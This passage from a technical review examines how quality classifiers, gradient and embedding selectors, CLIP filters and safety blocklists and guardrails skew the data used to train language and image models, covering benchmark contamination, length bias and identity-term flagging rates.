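| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 |
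| DataComp-LM | 4.308 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 (used for *Olmo 3*) | 4.086 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 |

FineWeb-Edu is the outlier, and DataComp-LM is close to the raw crawl. This agrees with what Wettig and colleagues found using other labels. FineWeb-Edu also had the fewest distinct word sequences, 3.2 million compared with 4.7 million for DataComp-LM.

The CuraWeb team's quality model gave FineWeb-Edu the highest overall rating, 0.610 against 0.521 for CuraWeb. The team attributes this to FineWeb-Edu's concentration on educational content. CuraWeb scored higher on practical helpfulness, one component of the rating, at 0.751 against 0.562. A quality model that gives credit for educational value will rate a corpus full of lessons highly, even if the corpus lacks other qualities.

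Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks after training on CuraWeb and 44.3% after training on FineWeb-Edu. This is weak evidence that covering more subjects improves scores, because the two corpora also differ in how their developers cleaned pages and removed duplicates. DataComp-LM's corpus has slightly higher entropy than CuraWeb, but the model trained on it scored lower, averaging 46.3%.

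### Pages that look like exam questions

A classifier could also favour pages that resemble the benchmarks themselves. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GAPERON*, the report on a set of French-English language models. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (very hard science questions), and wrote each one out with its solution as a separate page. They mixed these 35 pages with 99,965 pages from FineWeb, then had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

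DataComp-LM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K page in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark pages high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, gave the pages no marked advantage. They suggest the difference comes from the training data. DataComp-LM's reference texts are full of short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on ratings of how useful a page is for teaching in schools.

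If a filter keeps the top 5% of pages and all the benchmark pages are among them, their share of the data grows by a factor of

100% / 5% = 20

A filter that favors exam-style text can inflate the measured benefit of filtering in two ways. If test questions have leaked onto the web, the model is more likely to train on them, along with their answers. Even without leaks, the model trains on more text that resembles the tests. Either effect could raise benchmark scores by more than it improves the model at other tasks.

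Choosing pages that resemble benchmark questions can improve benchmark scores substantially. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, using only the benchmarks' training questions and removing overlaps with the test questions. The resulting models needed less than half the compute to match models trained on DataComp-LM's data, and they did better on nine of ten tests. The paper also reports that DataComp-LM's developers chose their filter's reference texts by comparing candidates' benchmark results, so it would not be surprising if the filter favored exam-like pages.

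The recovery in the HellaSwag score is also hard to interpret. Many of HellaSwag's passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and Wettig and colleagues give WikiHow pages as an example of a tutorial. Increasing the share of tutorials more than fivefold may have taught the model about everyday activities, or it may have just made the model more familiar with WikiHow pages.

### Whether filters spread leaked test questions

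The evidence that quality filters amplify benchmark leaks is weaker. The hidden-page test shows where a benchmark page would rank if it were in the crawl, but not how many such pages there are. It also used only 35 pages, all neatly laid out, whereas a leaked question on the real web might sit among advertisements or halfway down a forum thread. The later conference version, *Gaperon* (2026), presents the results as evidence that quality filters amplify contamination in training corpora, which is more than this test can show.

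Counts of actual overlaps suggest that filtering can raise the share of benchmark questions found in training data, though the datasets compared also differ in size and date. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers used DataComp-LM's data, and only 1% in that of OLMo 1. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* flags 28.4% of MMLU in DataComp-LM's filtered corpus, compared with 9.0% to 13.5% in six individual crawls from 2025. The classifier ranked GSM8K's pages just as high, but the filtered corpus has an overlap of only 0.4% with that benchmark, because a filter can only keep pages that were already in the crawl.

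It is also unclear how much the overlaps raise scores. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest. Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a different mix of data, had the same gap, and Llama 2 had a gap of 3.9 points. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have spread across the web and into everyone's training data. If leaks caused OLMo 2's entire gap, its MMLU score would be about 1.5 points too high (0.24 × 6.2).

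*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) ran the most direct test, removing documents that overlapped with benchmarks and training again. It found overlaps in 0.16% of unfiltered English documents and in 0.19% of the top tenth chosen by its own classifier. That is an increase of about a fifth, although a filter this strict could in principle have raised the rate tenfold. In French, the filter made no difference to the rate. Without the overlapping documents, the English model trained on filtered data did slightly worse but still beat the unfiltered baseline. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with the DataComp-LM classifier, which has the strongest preference for benchmark pages.

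### Is topic selection an error?

One defense of topic selection is that quality depends on the task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* questions whether anyone could rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without knowing what the model is for. The unfiltered web is not a neutral standard. Product pages take up four times as much of it as academic writing, which reflects what people sell online and has little to do with what a model should learn. DataComp-LM's filtered corpus is also more varied than the raw crawl when measured by the CuraWeb team's finer list of 105 subjects, with an entropy of 6.12 bits compared with 5.92.

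The mixture search also supports one effect of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the increase in science and technology text. The search did not measure educational value, but it multiplied the share of that text by six, compared with four for the classifier. A developer who wants a model to do well on exams would have chosen that increase deliberately.

Other shifts are harder to defend. This is how much each method multiplied a category's share of the data:

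| Category | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Mixture search |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | ×3.8 | ×6.1 |
| Academic writing | ×3.6 | ×6.3 |
| Tutorials | ×1.9 | ×5.7 |
| Home and hobbies | ×0.5 | ×1.9 |
| Education and jobs | ×1.6 | ×0.5 |
| Religion | ×1.7 | ×0.7 |

The classifier cut pages about home and hobbies, whereas the search nearly doubled them, and the classifier added pages about education and religion, which the search reduced. Wettig and colleagues warn that the search is sensitive to noise, so the figure for any one topic may be unreliable. But using the classifier to filter within the search's mixture gave better results overall, so its own proportions were worse even by the benchmarks that developers use to justify the classifier.

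Benchmarks can't show how a choice of topics affects performance on subjects they don't test. The best mixture for MMLU had almost no pages about fashion, sport or social life, and a developer who used it would see no penalty on MMLU. When *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected data for ten standard benchmarks, its models did best on those ten but were weaker elsewhere. Selecting for 39 other benchmarks produced more broadly capable models that were still competitive on the original ten.

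Godey and colleagues instead filtered for good writing, partly because they thought FineWeb-Edu was too closely aligned with benchmarks. A language model judge tended to prefer their models' text to that of comparable models in both English and French, but their models scored lower on benchmarks. They acknowledge that some of their engineering choices may have contributed to the lower scores.

The best cutoff for a filter may also depend on the size of the model. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, small training runs of 10²⁰ operations did best with the top 3% of the data, but the fitted trend puts the best cutoff at the top 30% for runs a thousand times larger. A developer who chooses a cutoff from small experiments could therefore give the full-size model too narrow a range of subjects.

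## What do embedding- and gradient-based selectors respond to?

Selecting pages that resemble benchmark questions is one case of a broader approach, in which developers give a selector examples of what they want. The approach is most common in fine-tuning, where a team may need a few thousand training examples that improve a model at one task. The selector scores each candidate by its similarity to the target examples, so its choices depend on how it measures similarity.

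Embedding selectors keep the candidates whose embeddings are nearest to those of the target examples. When there are no target examples, developers often cluster the embeddings and draw from each cluster to get a varied selection.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced *LESS*, the best-known gradient selector. They briefly trained a model on a random 5% of about 270,000 instruction-response pairs, then computed the change each candidate would make to the model and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They did the same for a small set of target examples, such as 285 MMLU questions. They scored each candidate by its best match with any one target subtask and trained on the top 5%. This often worked better than training on all the data.

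### Clusters and topic

To see what clusters of embeddings capture, Wettig and colleagues sorted their 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 clusters and compared these with their labels for topic and format. They used normalised mutual information:

NMI(C; T) = 2 · I(C; T) / (H(C) + H(T))

I(C; T) is the information a page's cluster gives about its topic, and H is the entropy of each set of labels. The result is 0 if clusters and topics are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.

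| Pair of labels | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|
| Cluster and topic | 0.46 |
| Cluster and format | 0.13 |
| Topic and format | 0.10 |

A page's cluster therefore predicts its format little better than its topic does. Using 576 finer clusters didn't help, as the figures changed by at most 0.03. A developer who samples equally from every cluster gets a range of topics but could still end up with mostly product pages.

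Format affects what a model learns. Wettig and colleagues raised their benchmark average by 1.6 points when they searched for the best proportions of clusters, and by 3.0 points when they searched over topics and formats instead. The clusters came from a single embedding model, and another might separate formats better.

Embedding-based selection can also depend on document length. *Spokes* (2026) chose pretraining documents to maximise the diversity of their embeddings. The chosen documents averaged 827 tokens, against 1,230 for a random sample. An embedding model typically pools information from all of a document's tokens, which would tend to make the embeddings of long documents similar and those of short ones distinctive. When the embedding model was given at most 768 tokens of each document, the average length of the chosen documents rose to 1,136 tokens, closing about three quarters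 of the gap. Selecting for diverse gradients under the same limit gave longer documents than random selection, averaging 1,482 tokens.

### Why averaged gradients favour short examples

Gradient selectors have a length problem of their own, which follows from their basic formula. One training step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, the loss on target example z′ then changes by

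Δℓ(z′) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

A larger dot product means a larger drop in the target loss, so the simplest selector keeps the candidates with the largest dot products. But a dot product depends on size as well as direction:

∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′) = ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(z′)‖ cos θ

The angle θ measures how well the two gradients agree. The size of the candidate's gradient depends on its length, because developers usually average the loss over the tokens in the response. With n tokens, the example's gradient is (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. Suppose every token's gradient has size s and they all point in unrelated directions. They then partly cancel, and the average has size

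‖∇ℓ(z)‖ = s/√n

A 25-token response has a gradient of size s/5, and a 400-token response has one of size s/20, so the short response with a cosine of 0.1 scores the same as the long one with a cosine of 0.4. Short examples also get the most negative scores, but a selector that keeps only the top 5% discards those.

In real text, the tokens' gradients partly align, which weakens the effect. If they aligned completely, the effect would disappear. If developers summed the token losses instead of averaging them, the gradient's size would be s√n and the selector would favour long examples.

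Measurements support the derivation. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found a consistent negative correlation between gradient size and response length throughout training. Xia and colleagues found the same correlation. They report that selecting by dot product heavily favoured short examples and made the trained model markedly worse, so they used cosine similarity instead, which removes the effect of gradient size. *ClusterUCB* (2025) also normalises gradients to reduce length bias.

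The same length bias appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own responses. *LearnAlign* (2025) found that plain gradient matching picked problems with much shorter responses and performed worse than its own method, which replaces gradient size with a measure based on how often the model succeeds. Length may still be informative in this setting, because wrong answers may be longer than right ones.

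### Length after normalisation

Normalising removes the effect of gradient size, but a gradient's direction can still vary with the example's length. *TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared what three selectors chose for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from a general pool of 270,000 instructions. One of them, TAGCOS (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), needs no target examples because it clusters the candidates by their gradients and picks a subset to represent the whole pool. Another, also called TRIM, compares individual tokens. It records how the model represents each token in the target examples, giving more weight to tokens that stand out in the model's attention, then looks for similar representations in the candidates.

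| Selector | Average length (tokens) | GSM8K accuracy after training on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| TAGCOS | 259 | 18.7% |
| LESS | 323 | 20.7% |
| TRIM | 446 | 29.5% |
| Random choice | – | 18.2% |
| Whole pool | – | 30.3% |

Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that LESS and TAGCOS are biased towards short examples, but their comparison doesn't include the average length of the pool, so the lengths of the selected examples can't establish this. TRIM could be biased towards long examples, because half of the weight in its main score goes to the candidate's single best-matching token, and a longer text has more chances to contain a good match.

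The lengths also do not explain the accuracy. Long examples may contain more of the step-by-step working that helps with arithmetic, or TRIM may just detect such working better. On three other benchmarks, TRIM averaged 48.6% and LESS 48.3%.

### Rewording the target examples

Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds examples that need similar reasoning, while other methods often match language or topic. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested how much gradient selectors depend on wording in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*. They made five versions of each set of target examples, changing the phrasing or layout slightly but not the content, and selected 5% of the pool with each version. A selector that responded only to content would choose the same examples every time.

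They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either:

| Target task | LESS, Llama-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | Gu and colleagues' method, Llama-2-7B | Gu and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 69% | 49% | 72% | 67% |
| MMLU | 62% | 57% | 76% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 13% | 52% | 22% |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 41% | 63% | 42% | 50% |
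| HellaSwag | 23% | 18% | 49% | 37% |

An overlap of 23% means that two selections share about 37% of their examples, so rewording the instruction for HellaSwag replaced more than three fifths of what LESS chose. LESS clearly responds to more than wording, since two random selections of this size would overlap by less than 3%.

Gu and colleagues combined embedding similarity with gradients from a single layer near the middle of the model, which made selections more stable in nine of the ten cases. They chose that layer because its gradients were strong but changed little with wording. The effect on the trained models was small. Their method beat random selection by 2.1 points on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen, and on Qwen they report no significant advantage over LESS. Many different subsets may be about equally useful, in which case an unstable selector does little harm to benchmark scores. The test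 changed only the target examples, so it doesn't show which kinds of candidate examples gain or lose from a given wording.

### Choosing the longest responses

If some selectors favour short examples by accident, one alternative is to favour long ones on purpose. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ranked examples by response length and kept the longest. He compared this with choosing examples that ChatGPT rated highly and with drawing equally from 100 clusters of instruction embeddings. GPT-4 then judged each resulting model against one trained on the full dataset. In this table, 1 means that the two models were level, 2 that the selected data won every comparison, and 0 that it lost every one:

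| Selection | Alpaca, 1,000 examples | WizardLM, 4,200 examples | Dolly, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from clusters | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Highest ChatGPT ratings | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Longest responses | 1.45 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Shortest responses | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The longest responses won on all three datasets, although on WizardLM, Shen first tried 1,000 examples and lost to the full dataset.

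GPT-4 may simply favor long answers. Shen read 50 comparisons that the model trained on long responses had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the winner for being "more detailed". Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In another four, GPT-4 chose a worse answer for its detail. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length left 94% of its verdicts unchanged, which Shen takes as evidence against bias. But a judge strongly biased toward length might not be able to follow that instruction.

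Tests without a judge are more convincing. On seven benchmarks that don't require long answers, the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses averaged 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for the highest-rated examples and 47.9% for random ones. Much of that lead came from BBH, where fine-tuning on the other selections lowered the model's score.

Length is correlated with other features here too. In Alpaca, 70% of the instructions with the longest responses have "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" as their main verb. Keeping long responses therefore also means keeping writing tasks, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

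### A selector tested at fixed length

In *MADS*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether their selector was merely picking long instructions. MADS records which of a model's internal units respond strongly to each instruction. For every pattern of activity, it keeps the instruction that contains the most distinct patterns. Longer instructions have more tokens that can activate different units. The instructions MADS chose from Alpaca-GPT4 averaged 29 tokens, compared with 14 and 17 for two rival selectors.

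In a regression predicting whether MADS selects an instruction, the number of patterns had about 1.9 times the effect of length. This is weak evidence, because MADS uses the number of patterns to select instructions, so that number was bound to predict selection.

The other, better check trained one model on MADS's selection and another on a random set of instructions with the same distribution of lengths. Relative to training on the full dataset, MADS's selection improved results by an average of 5.10% and the length-matched set by 2.28%. By this measure, MADS keeps more than half of its advantage over the full dataset when length is held fixed.

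The size of that advantage depends heavily on the averaging. Bai and colleagues average percentage changes, so a small gain on a test with low scores counts for a lot. About half of the 5.10% comes from a coding test on which the score rose from 15.6 to 18.1. Averaging the six scores directly gives a different picture:

| Training data | Average of six tests |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | 45.4 |
| Random, with matched instruction lengths | 46.5 |
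| MADS | 46.8 |

The length-matched set accounts for about 80% of the gain, and the remaining 0.3 points could easily be noise. The team matched only instruction lengths, so response lengths could still differ between the two sets, and Shen's results suggest that response length matters.

### Whose images pass a CLIP filter

Developers also use embeddings to choose training images for many models. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and captions in the same embedding space, and the cosine between an image and its caption is used to measure how well they match. Developers of large image collections keep only the pairs that score above a cutoff. They want accurate captions, since many captions on the web are vague, wrong or written for search engines.

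*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, an image-text benchmark, and kept the top 30%. Pass rates differed most by language and source. English captions made up 35.5% of the sampled pairs and passed 48% of the time, which implies that other languages passed only about 20% of the time and that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. CLIP learned from English captions, so a low score for a Thai caption may show only that CLIP can't read it. A model trained without such pairs could lose cultural knowledge. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. This gap was smaller among English captions but didn't always disappear.

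To study people, Hong and colleagues searched captions for identity terms and used software to guess the age and gender of faces:

- Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms.
- Images of men passed 3.8 percentage points more often than images of women. Before filtering, there were 42% more images of men than of women, and afterwards there were 64% more.
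- The gender gap reversed with age. Girls passed more often than boys, but among older people, men passed more often than women.

Hong and colleagues call the pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups with fewer images to begin with often lost a larger share of them. The pattern didn't hold when they grouped faces by their similarity to a database of people who had stated their race. In that test, the filter removed the Asian group most often, followed by the White group, which was by far the largest.

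These are comparisons of known groups, with the added problem that software guessed the groups. Hong and colleagues point out that images of some groups may come from websites with better captions, which a fair filter would also favour. Stock photo sites, for example, depend on buyers finding images by description, and their pass rate was about 20 points higher than that of any other category. The audit shows that the filter changes who appears in the data, but not how much of the change comes from bias in CLIP itself.

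### Images that contain their own captions

Text in the image is another correlate, and for this one there is direct evidence from training. CLIP can recognize text, so an image can score well just because the caption's words are printed on it. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined 500 image-caption pairs from LAION, which its developers had already filtered with CLIP. In about 40% of the pairs, the image contained text that matched the caption. In about 20%, many of them book covers, the text was the only thing that matched. Pairs where only the text matches teach a model to recognize text, but little about what objects look like.

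Their remedy is to filter the data with a rewriting test. A program finds any text in the image and paints over it with the surrounding colour, and CLIP then scores how well the result matches the original caption. A photograph of a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label should still match the caption "vintage wine", while a book cover with its title painted over should no longer match its caption. The filter drops low-scoring pairs, and the model trains on the remaining pairs with their original, unpainted images.

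Maini and colleagues compared filters on 64 million LAION pairs, with the same amount of training each time, and tested the models on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects:

| Filter | Share of pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond LAION's own | 100% | 26.3% |
| CLIP score | 50% | 25.7% |
| Drop images whose text matches the caption | 86% | 29.1% |
| CLIP score with text painted over | 50% | 32.5% |

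The second and fourth filters both use CLIP scores and keep half of the pairs, so painting over the text accounts for the difference of nearly 7 points. On this collection, a stricter CLIP filter without that step was slightly worse than no further filtering. In a separate experiment, adding images with only matching text to a training set did about as much harm as adding mislabelled images. Images with both matching text and a matching object were as useful as images with no text.

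That last result explains why dropping every image with matching text works less well. Among the 500 hand-checked pairs, filtering by the painted-over score removed 95 of the 103 that matched by text alone, but it also wrongly removed 50 of the 96 that had both kinds of match. Text is a spurious correlate only if the goal is to recognise objects. A developer who wants a model to read signs and documents would have reason to keep some of the book covers.

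## Do safety filters flag harm, or mentions of certain people and subjects?

In the CLIP audit, captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often, even though it was only meant to check that captions matched their images. The connection is more direct for safety filters, because the abusive and pornographic pages they are meant to catch also use these words. How often a safety filter flags harmless uses of them depends partly on how it works.

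### Blocklists, toxicity classifiers and guardrails

The simplest kind of filter removes any page that contains a word from a blocklist, a list of forbidden words, whatever the word means there. Long pages are therefore more likely to be removed. Suppose each sentence on a harmless page has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the other sentences. A page of 50 sentences then passes the filter with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the filter removes about two in five such pages.

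A toxicity classifier can count a harmless word as evidence of toxicity if the word is more common in its toxic training examples than in its non-toxic ones. Suppose "transgender" appears in 2% of the toxic examples and 0.5% of the non-toxic ones. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence will multiply the odds of toxicity by 4 when a comment contains the word, which would raise a score of 20% to 50%. A classifier that uses context can avoid this mistake if its training data include enough harmless mentions.

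A guardrail model is usually a much larger language model, fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe according to a written list of harms. It can use the whole sentence, so it should be better at telling a news report from an insult. But it learns from labelled examples, and if those examples mention a group mostly in unsafe contexts, it can learn the same association between the group and harm.

### The C4 blocklist

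C4 is a web corpus from 2020, used to train Google's T5 model. Its developers removed every page that contained a word from a list originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may still have been harmful, because the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene language, which can appear in a page on any subject.

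The team also measured how strongly removal was associated with each of 22 sets of identity terms, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ p(removed | term appears) / p(removed) ]

Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, ahead of those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual", which suggests that the list penalised the subject of sexuality as well as particular minorities. When the team read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that most of the removed pages with these words did contain the offensive or sexual material the list was meant to catch.

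Developers have kept using blocklists on web data, although Dodge and colleagues recommend against it, partly because this one also removed African American English at a much higher rate than white-aligned English.

### Seven filters and 128,000 mentions of people

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to harmful training text. These included blocklists, toxicity classifiers, bans on particular websites, and reliance on trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They also found that developers had become less open. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 described no such filtering, and the Gemma report covered it in one short, general paragraph. Outside researchers can therefore audit only the filters that developers publish or describe well enough to rebuild.

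Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven of these on five samples from an August 2024 web crawl. They found the names of people in each sample and used Wikidata, a public database, to look up their gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed:

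| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
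| Resemblance to Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that safety filters make women more under-represented. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but tiny. The Shutterstock list, for example, would reduce women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The last filter in the table, which scores quality, would raise it to 24.7%. In a pipeline that used both, the quality filter's effect would far outweigh the safety filter's.

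Some of the gender gap may also come from correct removals. Among the Western women whose mentions the safety filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. If most of those mentions came from pornographic pages, removing them was correct. The benchmark doesn't separate such mentions from harmless ones.

The words that triggered the lists are clearer evidence of mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", and since the benchmark used sentences that name people, some of these matches were probably the name Dick. The most frequent matches for Hatebase included "married to" and "of white", which are ordinary phrases in a biography or a description.

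The safety classifiers often disagreed about what to remove. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. The quality filters could not replace either classifier. The quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a safety filter had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of the data after filtering.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

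Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to guardrails and to general mentions of gender and nationality. They started with 102,727 English pages from the same crawl and extracted sentences that mentioned these identities. They tested four filters that developers use on training data and three guardrails, each with about 8 billion parameters. This table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged:

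| System | Basis for its decisions | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shutterstock | List of sexual words | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma | Classifier trained on labelled comments | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | Model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | Meta's 14 categories of risk | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
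| MD-Judge | 66 categories from a safety benchmark | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's categories, including "controversial" | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, which the team attributes to its lack of slurs against transgender people.

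The pattern doesn't extend to every minority. Llama-Guard flagged 18.9% of sentences about non-binary people and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, each below its rate for men. All three guardrails also had unusually low flagging rates for Western Asia, which includes much of the Middle East, and for Western and Northern Europe.

### Effects of the audit's sampling

These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, mainly because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them on 72,659 sentences that they describe as flagged by at least one filter. In the earlier benchmark, the Shutterstock list removed 2% to 4% of mentions from the same crawl, compared with 47% to 77% here.

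Selecting sentences this way can create a difference between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a list of sexual words flags 20 in each. Other filters flag 5 more sentences about the first group and 20 more about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the list flags 20/25 = 80% for the first group and 20/40 = 50% for the second, though it flags 2% of all sentences about each group. That gap is about as large as the real one between transgender and cisgender mentions for the Shutterstock list.

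The description of the set can't be quite right either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences weren't flagged by any filter. The paper also gives the combined total of the flagged and unflagged sets as 308,308, but their sizes add up to 329,869.

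The guardrails' rates are more informative, because the team didn't use guardrails to select the sentences. But transgender mentions in this set were much more likely to appear with sexual words, and guardrails are supposed to flag some sexual content. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Llama-Guard flagged only sentences that the Shutterstock list also flagged, and flagged the same fraction of them for both groups. The cisgender rates put that fraction at 21.5/48.5 ≈ 44%. The predicted rate for transgender mentions is then

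0.44 × 76.8% ≈ 34%

The actual rate was 38.1%, so sexual vocabulary could explain at most about three quarters of Llama-Guard's gap. The same calculation gives 52% for MD-Judge and 69% for Qwen3Guard, slightly above their actual rates, so vocabulary could explain all of their gaps. These explained shares are upper limits. The list and the guardrails agreed only partly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 for Llama-Guard and 0.50 for the other two, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

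The audit shows that the guardrails flag sentences about transgender people more often in this sample, but not that the identity word is the reason. To test whether it is, the team could have replaced "transgender" with "cisgender" in the same sentences and run the guardrails again.

### Central American mentions

The most extreme result is for Central America, where the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences, Qwen3Guard 98.7%, Llama-Guard 95.9% and MD-Judge 65.9%. Llama-Guard flagged 26.2% of sentences for all other regions combined. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that the filters erase Central America from training data.

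More likely, many of the sentences came from a few pornographic or escort sites. Shutterstock is a list of sexual vocabulary, so words like "Guatemalan" are very unlikely to have triggered it. Almost every sentence must also have contained a sexual word, which wouldn't happen in varied text about Central American food, politics or football, even if filters had selected it. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, so few seem to have been abusive.

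The paper doesn't report how many Central American sentences there were, how many websites they came from, or which words triggered the list. Hatebase's rate of 0.2% implies at least about 400 sentences, but a few pages of repetitive advertisements could contain that many. Counting the source pages and the matching words would show whether that happened. Without those counts, the figure is poor evidence of bias against Central Americans.

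### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics undergraduates read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. The text they would have kept included a film critic's description of a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera, and an explanation of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

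Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, where at least one system had to be wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, giving the same answer 85% of the time (kappa 0.46). If they removed text at similar rates, those figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of all 500 sentences, including 9% that both would have removed. The students would therefore have removed flagged sentences about as often as the rest of the sample, which suggests that a flag did little to predict their decisions, at least among these hard cases.

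Some of the students' reasons for keeping text are also debatable. They would have kept 22 sentences, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, to preserve the visibility of sex workers, but removed 41 similar sentences for treating sex workers as commodities. A developer might reasonably drop all of these as spam. Their task was to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could choose to keep text they considered harmful.

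All four filters also failed to flag two advertisements that an annotator considered harmful, one for cannabis sweets and one for interactive sex shows. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%. More than two thirds of the sentences Llama-Guard labelled unsafe fell under privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. Three quarters of those MD-Judge labelled unsafe, or 2,948 sentences, fell under toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the filters do target.

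Those 2,948 sentences are only possible misses, because the audit uses guardrails as the standard for what filters miss but also reports that people would keep nine tenths of what guardrails flag. Guardrails also normally check what a user asks a chatbot or what it answers, whereas the audit gave them isolated sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

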